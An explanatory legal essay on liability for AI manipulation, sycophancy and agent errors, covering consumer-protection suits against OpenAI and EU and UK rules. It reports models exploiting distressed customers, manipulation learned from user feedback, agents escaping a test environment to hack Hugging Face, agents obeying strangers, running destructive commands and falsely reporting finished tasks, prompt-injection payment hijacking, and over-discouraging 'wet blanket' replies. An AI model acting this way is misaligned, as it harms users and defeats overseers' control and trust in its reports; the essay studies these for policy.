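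Fourteen of the models pushed the option they were told to sell, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to do it. Among the nine open-weight models, exploitation was 10.4 percentage points more common with customers who were short of money than with those who were not, after subtracting the difference that existed without a sales goal. The effect of distress was 6.7 points. One model told a customer not to bother with a second opinion before spinal surgery and cited company policy as a reason to comply.

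Comparing the twin messages resembles the legal test for factual cause, because it shows what the model would have written without the sales goal and the disclosure. It doesn't show whether customers would have followed the advice, but other experiments suggest that many would. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people made financial or emotional decisions with help from an AI adviser that had a hidden objective. According to Jiang and colleagues, the hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and people still rated the advisers as helpful.

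In DeepMind experiments, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India consider a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, and others read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only the goal.

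The model generally changed more minds about policy and investment than the cards did. But in the policy conversations, explicitly instructing the model to manipulate made it no more persuasive, although it used over three times as many manipulative cues. The instruction did help on some measures in the investment and health tasks. A plaintiff who was talked into something may therefore have trouble proving that the manipulative sentences persuaded them when the same reply also contained good arguments.

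### How it arises without anyone intending it

A model can learn to manipulate users without anyone writing manipulative text for it. Developers often refine a model by having it write many answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends on users' approval, the training rewards whatever wins approval, which can include manipulation. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models this way on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, a model could learn to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

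Real users also reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study in *Science*, people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than the alternative. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

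Engagement targets can have the same effect. If a product team tests two versions of a companion and keeps the one with longer conversations, it will tend to keep the one that says "before you go", even if nobody on the team thought of it as manipulation. De Freitas and colleagues could not see inside the companies, so their audit does not show whether anyone planned those farewells.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Among other changes, it began to reward the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled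 their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT-4o update looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users over the testers. It had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

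This account gives plaintiffs strong evidence of a breach. OpenAI knew of the danger, had a warning from its own experts, and lacked a test it could easily have afforded. The company could answer that it withdrew the update within days, and that no one can predict how several harmless-looking changes will combine. American courts also generally refuse to treat a company's later fixes as proof that it was careless before, since that would discourage companies from making them. The account also concerns an update that lasted only a few days, whereas the California plaintiffs blame GPT-4o over a much longer period.

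### What current models score

Developers do not publish a common score for manipulation. The test by Jiang and colleagues is the closest substitute from outside the companies, and it shows a large gap between models. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever its instructions said. The older GPT-4.1-mini did so in 66.9% when told to, and the Gemini models in 86.5% to 91.4%. Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest Gemini model in the test, also exploited vulnerable customers, and its rate of exploitation rose by 21.6 points when customers had money trouble. The test did not include any of Anthropic's models.

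Anthropic's own reports on its models are mixed. In June 2026 it described Claude Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising. In July it rated Claude Opus 5 about level with its predecessor on user wellbeing. It had also reported in June that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, claude.ai. A company that builds a companion or an agent on the same model does not automatically get those instructions, so it would have to find the problem and write its own.

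These are all test results, and good results can mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Precautions in training and testing

One obvious precaution is to stop rewarding a model for keeping people talking. The evidence for this is good but indirect. The simulated-user experiments and the GPT-4o episode both point to rewarding user approval as a cause of manipulation, but neither shows what happens when a developer removes only that reward from a product. Flourish was the only one of the six companion apps that sold no premium add-ons, and the only one that never manipulated a departing user. But it is also a wellness app from a company with a public-benefit charter, so the lack of a sales motive may not fully explain the difference.

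A ban on using any user feedback would go too far. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a developer that ignored it would make a worse product. Time spent in the app, however, measures the company's success more than the user's, particularly for an agent, whose user generally wants the job done quickly. A developer that trains an agent to maximise that time should have to explain why.

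The case for testing before release is stronger, because OpenAI provides a real example of what happens without it. Scores also vary among models, which suggests that developers can address the problems a test finds, though OpenAI has not explained what changed between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-6.1-sol.

If 2% of users are susceptible to manipulation and a model manipulates all of them, a test on 1,000 typical users will still show a pass rate of about 98%. Tests therefore need many simulated users who are lonely, frightened or short of money, paired with others who aren't. The tests should use the finished product with its real instructions, since a model that behaves well on its own may behave badly once a business gives it a sales target. Counting manipulative phrases isn't enough, because Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of such phrases did not consistently predict whether people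 changed their minds.

Tests on real people are slower and more expensive, but a large developer can afford some. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored, on a test of running influence campaigns, within the range of one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company added that the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets. A small provider could reasonably rely on its supplier's tests of the model and check only what it has added itself.

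For users, the main drawbacks of testing are later releases and overcorrection. A developer that trains hard against flattery may end up with a model that discourages good ideas, as Anthropic's "wet blanket" figures suggest. The same test should therefore measure both flattery and excessive discouragement.

### Warmth without pressure

Limits on emotional appeals are the least burdensome precaution and, for farewells, the best supported. When a user says goodbye, an app can simply say goodbye back. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,160 people, those whose goodbye was met with a mention of "one more thing" expected no more enjoyment from continuing than those who got a plain farewell, so users lose very little if the app drops this tactic. The provider loses some engagement, but a court applying the Hand formula should not count that as a burden, because the engagement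 consists of people staying after they have said they want to leave.

Adults may still want an affectionate or even clingy companion chatbot. Such chatbots can relieve loneliness, and Replika users described something like grief when the company removed erotic roleplay. A rule against all human-like expression would take such companionship away from people who know they are talking to software.

But a developer can keep a model's friendly tone and still train it not to approve of everything. Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of replies, and found that a friendly, human-like tone did not change how much a sycophantic reply distorted people's judgment. Making a sycophantic model sound colder would therefore not reduce that distortion.

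A more serious difficulty is that most people in the Ibrahim study preferred the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, so a company could argue that it merely gave them what they wanted. Yet 45.4% preferred one of the other two versions, so making sycophancy the default would not suit everyone. Someone who chooses a supportive style also hasn't agreed to be told that a dangerous plan is good. For fiction, a sensible limit might be that a character can be as possessive as the user likes during the story, but must let the user leave and must not claim to be human when the user sincerely asks.

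### Breaks, crises and children

The evidence for reminders to take a break is much weaker. None of the experiments described above tested one, and there is some reason to doubt that they work. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which people who recognised manipulative design still said that it influenced them, and a reminder does little more than help people notice. A reminder interrupts users only briefly, so a developer might reasonably include one, but it should not expect a jury to accept a pop-up in place of fixing the product.

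There is more support for requiring better replies to people in crisis. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 2025 update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The update cut the share of replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI has since added tests for users' emotional reliance, and for signs of psychosis or mania in users, to its routine checks before release. Under the rule in *The T. J. Hooper*, a plaintiff suing another company can now point to these tests as a precaution that a major developer already takes.

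OpenAI judged by its own standards that the replies had improved, but nobody has shown how many users came to less harm as a result. A referral alone may not be enough, which is an issue in the Raine case. Referrals also inconvenience people who were never at risk, such as a novelist writing about suicide who keeps getting a helpline number.

Children need protection more than adults do, but they are harder to study. The experiments on sycophancy and farewells recruited adults, since few ethics boards would approve a study that manipulates lonely teenagers. Yet nearly a third of American teenagers say they have serious conversations with AI instead of people, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cite. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did. This shows that a developer can build such limits, but not how much harm they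 prevent.

The duty to protect children rests mainly on foreseeability. A developer does not need a trial on children to expect that a tactic that keeps adults engaged against their wishes will also work on a 14-year-old. The main drawback is that an app has to work out who is a child, so adults must either prove their age or accept that the system will sometimes mistake them for children and restrict them.

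### Watching after release

OpenAI noticed the update's sycophancy within two days because it was monitoring how people used the model. It has since explained why it needs checks both before and after release. Tests before release focus on long, difficult conversations close to the worst case, while measurements after release show how common a problem is and whether people have started using the product differently.

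This kind of monitoring is better at catching sudden changes than the slow ones that worry Lange. For example, people in the three-week study felt steadily more understood by the sycophantic AI, and a company could detect this trend only by following the same users over time.

Outsiders can do some of the monitoring for manipulation. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise exploitative selling from the customer's message and the assistant's reply, and it was right 83% of the time. General-purpose models without special training were right at most 62% of the time, so a company that relies on another chatbot to check its own is taking a weak precaution. The trained detector also missed more cases when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because a sentence that exploits a person's distress looks much like one that comforts them.

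When a business had told its assistant to hide the sales goal, the detector still detected the exploitation but could not reliably attribute it. On commercial models, it did little better than chance at distinguishing exploitation the business had caused from exploitation the model had produced unprompted. Training on examples of hidden goals helped considerably. Jiang and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, making businesses register their commercial goals with the platform that hosts them. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff can demand the hidden instructions if somebody kept them, so a developer that lets other businesses write those instructions would be wise to require them to keep copies.

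## What does consumer protection law already forbid?

Consumer protection law might help the Lisbon user whose agent picks a decent hotel because the hotel pays the agent's provider a commission, even though negligence law does not. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, settled a similar case against LendEDU, which ran a student loan comparison website. LendEDU had called its rankings objective, but the FTC alleged that lenders could pay for a higher place. The company agreed to pay $350,000, and the FTC did not have to show that any borrower had chosen the wrong loan.

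The FTC could do this because it enforces rules about how businesses behave, whereas a negligence claim compensates somebody for an injury. Lost money alone counts as harm, so the economic loss rule doesn't stop the agency. Users may have waived some of their claims by accepting the terms of service, but they can't waive the government's.

### The American tests

The FTC Act forbids unfair and deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions: it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to each of many people is enough, but emotional distress ordinarily isn't. The last condition resembles the Hand formula because it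 weighs the harm against what consumers would lose if the practice stopped.

A practice is deceptive if it involves a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A claim or omission is material if it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as teenagers, the question is how a reasonable member of that group would understand the practice.

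Complete silence about a danger is usually not deceptive, but it can still be unfair. International Harvester sold tractors that could spurt hot fuel when a farmer opened the tank, and for years it gave no adequate warning. In 1984 the FTC found this silence unfair but not deceptive. A provider that conceals its agent's weaknesses therefore can't avoid liability just by making no claims about them.

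States have their own versions of these laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI relies on an older, looser definition from Florida's Supreme Court, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious. Under that definition, the state need not show that users were unable to avoid the harm. But a Florida appeal court applied the three-part federal test in 2014, and the attorney general argues that OpenAI's conduct is unfair under that test too.

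### Both tests applied to one agent

A hypothetical AI travel agent costs $15 a month. Its provider advertises that it "gets every booking right", although the provider's tests show that it enters the wrong dates in one out of 100 bookings. To cancel, a subscriber has to ask the agent, which responds to the first two requests with a plea to stay and a question about the next trip.

The advertisement is deceptive because its claim is definite and false, and reliability matters to anyone who hands over a credit card. A warning deep in the terms of service that the agent may make mistakes would not save the provider, because the FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement leaves. If the provider had called the agent "your brilliant travel companion", the case would be much weaker, since reasonable people don't take vague praise literally.

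The pleas to stay are better suited to the unfairness test. If 40,000 people a year give up and pay for another month, together they lose $600,000, which is substantial even though nobody would sue over $15. The pleas do nothing for subscribers, so no benefit offsets the loss. The provider's best argument is that people could have avoided the charge by asking a third time.

The FTC similarly alleged that Amazon had signed people up for its Prime subscription without clear consent and made cancelling so laborious that employees named the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing.

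If the agent were free and merely kept people talking, the unfairness case would be harder to make. In experiments, clingy farewells extended chats by a minute or so, which is not a substantial injury. The FTC would need evidence that heavy users had lost money or damaged their health. It might do better to argue deception, because a provider whose agent claims to miss its users is misrepresenting the product, and the misrepresentation is material if it persuades them to stay.

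### Florida's case against OpenAI

Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies was the first by any state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Four of Florida's ten counts fall under the state's consumer protection statute. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product defect, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

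The deception count is mainly about OpenAI's safety claims. OpenAI advertised that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and told the public that safety was core to its mission. The Florida Attorney General says both statements were false, and cites the death of Adam Raine and other suicides. The state also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, cut months of safety testing to a week, and let Altman overrule staff who wanted more time.

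A court could test the statement about teenagers against evidence, but the one about OpenAI's mission is closer to an aspiration. Florida also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which sounds like the vague praise that the law usually allows.

Florida's complaint touches on agents through OpenAI's advertising. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said people could use it to "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries". Florida alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for complex tasks while knowing that it was often wrong. But the state's evidence of unreliability comes mostly from chat, including wrong tax advice and a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers. Neither shows how often an agent makes booking errors. OpenAI can also point to ChatGPT's notice that it makes mistakes, though Florida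 says several of the company's advertisements carried no such warning.

The state also accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to make users dependent on it. It cites a memory feature that was on by default, expressions of emotion, suggestions that prolong the conversation, and a *Washington Post* finding that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no" in 47,000 conversations. The state alleges that OpenAI wanted longer conversations because they bring in more training data and paid subscriptions.

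The best example is Allan Brooks, one of the California plaintiffs. According to the complaint, ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, then told him he needed the paid version to develop it, and he upgraded at once. If that is true, the flattery led directly to a purchase, and consumer law applies much more readily to a purchase than to a delusion.

Some of the other evidence is weaker. Florida relies on a four-week study by the MIT Media Lab in which people who spent more time on ChatGPT were lonelier. Participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Florida also treats sycophancy as a deliberate feature, while OpenAI describes the sycophancy in its April 2025 update as an accident of training. The state doesn't need to prove it was deliberate, because neither test requires intent.

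Another count concerns children's data. The federal law COPPA requires online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, if the service is directed at children or knows it is dealing with one. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of the state's ChatGPT users are under 13, that a child can enter a false date of birth, and that OpenAI collects data from people who have no account. Florida is suing under state law rather than COPPA itself, arguing that a violation of COPPA is an unfair practice. Proving what OpenAI knew will be the difficult part, since general reports that children use chatbots don't identify any particular child.

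Florida wants damages, court orders against the alleged practices, parental consent for young children, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the statute, a violation counts as wilful even if the company only should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so a careless company can owe the full penalty. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million.

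Florida's consumer statute does not apply to claims for personal injury or death. The state can argue that this exclusion does not bar its claims under the statute, because it seeks penalties and court orders rather than compensation for the people who died. The exclusion may explain why the attorney general added six counts under other laws.

### The suits of October and November 2026

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to bring. The states' main charge is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They cite its age ratings, an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and safeguards that users can easily get around. Arizona also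 alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The states also repeat the accusations about engineered dependence and children's data, and Montana brings a claim under its privacy law. The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

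These suits go further than Florida's on agents because, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In an August letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that the company had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated. All eight states raise the danger of rogue agents, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests its agents.

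California filed its own suit, centred on the incident, on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also seeks $2,500 for each proven violation (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026).

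California's argument about misleading customers may be the harder one to win. Hugging Face was attacked, and its loss did not depend on believing anything OpenAI had said. Someone choosing an assistant to book hotels may not care how the company isolates its test models, which makes it hard to show that the statements were material. But California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, and the state's public nuisance claim doesn't require that any customer was misled.

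### OpenAI's reply and the rulings so far

OpenAI responded to the eight states by pointing to its "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). These include parental controls, break reminders, and a feature set called ChatGPT for Teens, launched in August 2026. The company also told reporters that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so to learn, find information, build skills or get things done. Boone quotes a spokesperson who said of California's suit that the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

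The average of 15 minutes is a weak defence, because a small group of teenagers, the ones the states are worried about, could still be spending hours a day on ChatGPT. The new protections are more relevant because they weaken the case for a court order, though they can't undo deception that happened before OpenAI introduced them.

The only reported ruling in these cases came in September 2026, when a federal judge sent Florida's case back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. OpenAI had wanted to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Two weeks after the ruling, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's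 *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. By early December there was no reported decision on that request, or on whether any of the states' consumer claims against OpenAI are legally valid.

Cases against other technology companies give the states some reason for confidence. In May 2026 an Iowa court let the state's consumer fraud suit against the gaming platform Roblox proceed, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Newsroom*. Levy reports that in August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, ending a trial over teenagers' use of social media. Meta also promised stronger safety measures for children, but the settlement leaves the legal questions open.

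### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has moved more cautiously than the states. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots, how they test for harm, and what they do to protect children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, and they don't allege that anyone broke the law. Its comparable study of social media and video streaming took nearly four years.

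The FTC's AI cases up to the end of 2025 mostly concerned exaggerated advertising. DoNotPay sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to tell past subscribers about the service's limits. The same reasoning would cover a provider that advertises an agent as reliable without measuring its errors.

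The FTC's willingness to bring such cases depends partly on who runs it. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

### European Union law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 comes closer to a duty of care. It forbids business practices that fall short of "professional diligence" and are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Professional diligence means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect of a business in that field. The Directive also bans misleading claims, misleading omissions, and aggressive practices such as harassment and undue influence. It does not require any injury beyond the distorted decision.

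In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission interpreted "decision" broadly to include continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed. An AI companion that talks a departing user into staying could therefore break the law even if it is free and the user loses only a few minutes. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but it gives European regulators an argument that the FTC would struggle to make.

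In 2024, in a case about an Italian bank that offered loans together with insurance, the EU's Court of Justice held that an average consumer is reasonably well informed and careful, but may still be subject to cognitive biases. This makes it harder for a company to argue that an average consumer is sensible enough to ignore a chatbot's pleading. If a practice is likely to affect only an identifiable group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the business could foresee this, courts judge the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

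Italy's competition authority has already used these rules against an AI company. In June 2025, it opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek because the company's warnings about false answers were inadequate. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings.

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, separately bans companies from selling or using an AI system that uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour, again only if significant harm is likely. Fines can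 reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5's threshold of significant harm excludes most of what an ordinary agent does wrong. An airline customer talked into the voucher instead of the refund would lose $270. That is probably too little for Article 5, unless a court adds up the losses of many customers or treats the sum as significant for someone short of money. The 2005 Directive would easily cover the same advice, because it has no such threshold. A chatbot that drew a lonely teenager towards suicide would be a much stronger case under Article 5.

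Developers will also argue about the word "purposefully", since a model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it. But Article 5 covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not the objective. A developer that released a model after its own tests showed that the model manipulated people would have trouble arguing that the manipulation was accidental.

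The Commission is planning a Digital Fairness Act to deal with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. Its 2024 review of existing law estimated that harmful online practices cost European consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The act would still need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so it creates no duties yet.

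### British law

The United Kingdom has the most direct official advice on agents. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA advises businesses to tell customers they are dealing with an AI if that might affect their decisions, to train and test the agent for compliance with consumer law, to monitor it, and to fix problems quickly.

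In one of the CMA's examples, which closely resembles the Lisbon case, a company offers an agent that asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. Its results should be accurate and match the customer's criteria. The company should also disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks the results, and any links with suppliers. A company that hid a hotel commission would plainly fail to meet these standards, and so would one whose agent kept returning hotels in March to people who had asked for May.

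The CMA also wants a human "in the loop" to check that an agent is making correct decisions. The examples in its guidance describe an experienced person regularly reviewing the agent's exchanges and customers' complaints. This is more realistic than a literal reading of the requirement, since checking every booking would remove most of the reason for having an agent.

RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out that the guidance is not legally binding. The law behind it is binding, however, and under a 2024 Act the CMA can decide that a company has broken it without first going to court, fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and make it compensate consumers. The CMA's first cases under these powers, opened in November 2025, concerned matters such as hidden fees and misleading countdown clocks, not AI agents.

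British law may fit less well when a false claim misleads the agent rather than the user. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, ask whether tests built around an average consumer's decision will still work when software makes the purchase. Suppose a hotel's website falsely claims that only one room is left, and the agent books it immediately. The user never saw the claim, so was not misled in the ordinary sense. The CMA's starting point is that the law applies whether people decide for themselves or delegate the decision to software. That seems right, since the user spends money because of a false claim either way, but no court has had to apply the existing wording to such a case.

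### The limits of enforcement

A regulator can pursue only a few cases out of thousands. The FTC had roughly 1,200 employees in 2025 to handle both consumer protection and competition across most of the American economy. States partly make up for limited staff by using private law firms, and lawyers from one such firm, Keller Postman, signed Florida's complaint. These firms help a state sue a company the size of OpenAI, but they have less reason to pursue a small provider whose agent cheats people out of $15.

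Individuals have little power to enforce these laws themselves. The FTC Act gives them no right to sue. State consumer laws usually do, but the sums are small, and terms of service often require users to bring claims one at a time before a private arbitrator. The FTC can't always recover the money either. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had most often used to get refunds through the courts. Since 2022, EU countries have had to give consumers remedies such as compensation or a price reduction, but somebody who has lost €200 is unlikely to hire a lawyer to claim them.

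Unfairness is also harder to prove against an agent than against a website. Amazon's cancellation process was a fixed series of pages, which investigators could photograph and count. An agent writes a new reply each time and may pressure only one user in 50. A regulator would need the provider's logs or paired tests like those of Jiang and colleagues. The provider may also replace the model long before a trial, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o.

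## Who bears the loss when an agent errs or is hijacked?

A user whose agent spent money wrongly may get nothing back, even when a regulator wins a case. Whether the user can recover the money depends mostly on contract law, payment law and the provider's terms of service.

An imaginary agent has access to its user's email and debit card. The user tells it to "book a good hotel in New York" for two nights, expecting to pay about $300 a night. The agent interprets "good" as luxurious and books a non-refundable suite at $1,100 a night, which leaves the user $1,600 worse off. A month later, the agent reads a web page where a stranger has planted instructions, mistakes them for its user's, and pays the stranger $700.

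### Who could have prevented it

| | The New York booking | The hijacked payment |
|---|---|---|
| User | Name a maximum price | Give the agent less access to money |
| Provider | Show the total and wait for approval, or cap spending | Block payments to unknown recipients |
| Model developer | Train the model to ask when a request is vague | Train the model to ignore instructions in what it reads |
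| Merchant or website | Allow a short period for free cancellation | Check its pages for text planted by outsiders |

The user could have prevented the expensive booking by adding five words, "for under $300 a night", but had no such easy defence against the planted instructions. The provider could have prevented both losses with fairly little effort.

The model developer is less able to prevent the overspending. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's technology regulator, points out that model developers shape an agent's underlying behaviour but have limited insight into how people will use it. Companies closer to the user know more about the task but have less influence over the model. It would therefore make sense to hold the developer responsible for how well the model resists planted instructions, and the provider responsible for limiting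 the damage when that resistance fails.

The hotel did nothing wrong in the New York case. It sold a suite at its usual price and may have turned away another guest.

### How often agents fail

There are no reliable public figures for how often ordinary users' agents err or are hijacked. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents of Chaos* that existing safety tests are often too constrained to show how agents behave in real use. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents fail.

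Researchers documented 11 cases of failure. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

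Some attempts failed. The agents recognised malicious instructions that a researcher broadcast to them, for example, and refused to help forge emails.

The study is better evidence that these failures are foreseeable than of how often they happen. After reading it, a provider could hardly claim that nobody expected an agent to obey a stranger. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses and needed only one example of each. The agents also had broader powers than a booking agent needs, and they ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. Shapira and colleagues found, too, that the agents could not reliably recognise when to defer to their owners, the same weakness that leads an agent to guess what "good" means.

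Even a low failure rate can be costly when someone is attacking the agent. If planted instructions work on one visit in 10,000 and agents visit the page 500,000 times, the attacker would collect 50 payments of $700, or $35,000, and could keep rewording the instructions to raise the success rate. Honest mistakes don't get worse in this way, so a provider should tolerate a much lower rate of hijacking than of honest mistakes.

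### Precautions that care could demand

Narrow permissions are the best protection against hijacking because they work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. Shapira and colleagues used OpenClaw, open-source software that by default has access to all the files, passwords and services on the computer where the user installs it. They ran it on separate machines, where an owner could, for example, let an agent read a calendar but not change it. An agent that can pay only hotels could not have sent $700 to a stranger, whatever instructions the web page contained. It also couldn't pay a private landlord, so some users would want to add recipients themselves.

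A spending limit would have prevented the New York booking. But a limit of $800 per trip, which leaves some room above the $600 the user expected to pay, would have allowed the $700 payment.

Asking the user to confirm a payment can help with both failures if the message shows the right information. If the model writes the message, planted instructions might lead it to describe the stranger's $700 as a hotel deposit. The provider should therefore copy the recipient and amount into the message directly from the payment order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol goes further and requires two digitally signed records, an Intent Mandate and a Cart Mandate, as FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains. These tie the payment to the limits the user set, so planted text cannot silently change the order. But signing does not make a vague request, such as "a good hotel in New York", any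 more specific.

Some companies already ask users to approve every payment. Users of ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some American subscribers on 13 November 2026, approve each payment with a check such as Face ID, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). Chargeflow, which sells payment-dispute software, adds that OpenAI plans spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date.

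Article 26 of the European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would require providers to let consumers choose among three settings: confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria such as a price threshold, or confirm none.

Some mistakes will get past every check, so an agent should make them easy to undo. It could book refundable rooms unless the user says otherwise, or hold a booking for an hour before paying. Refundable rooms often cost more, which is a drawback for users who rarely change their plans. The ability to undo a transaction is of little use against a thief, who will move the money as soon as it arrives.

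Logs help users and courts establish what happened, but a log that only repeats the model's account is unreliable. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sometimes reported success when the files showed otherwise, so the log should come from the payment and email systems. It should also include the text the agent read, because otherwise a hijacked payment may look like an ordinary mistake.

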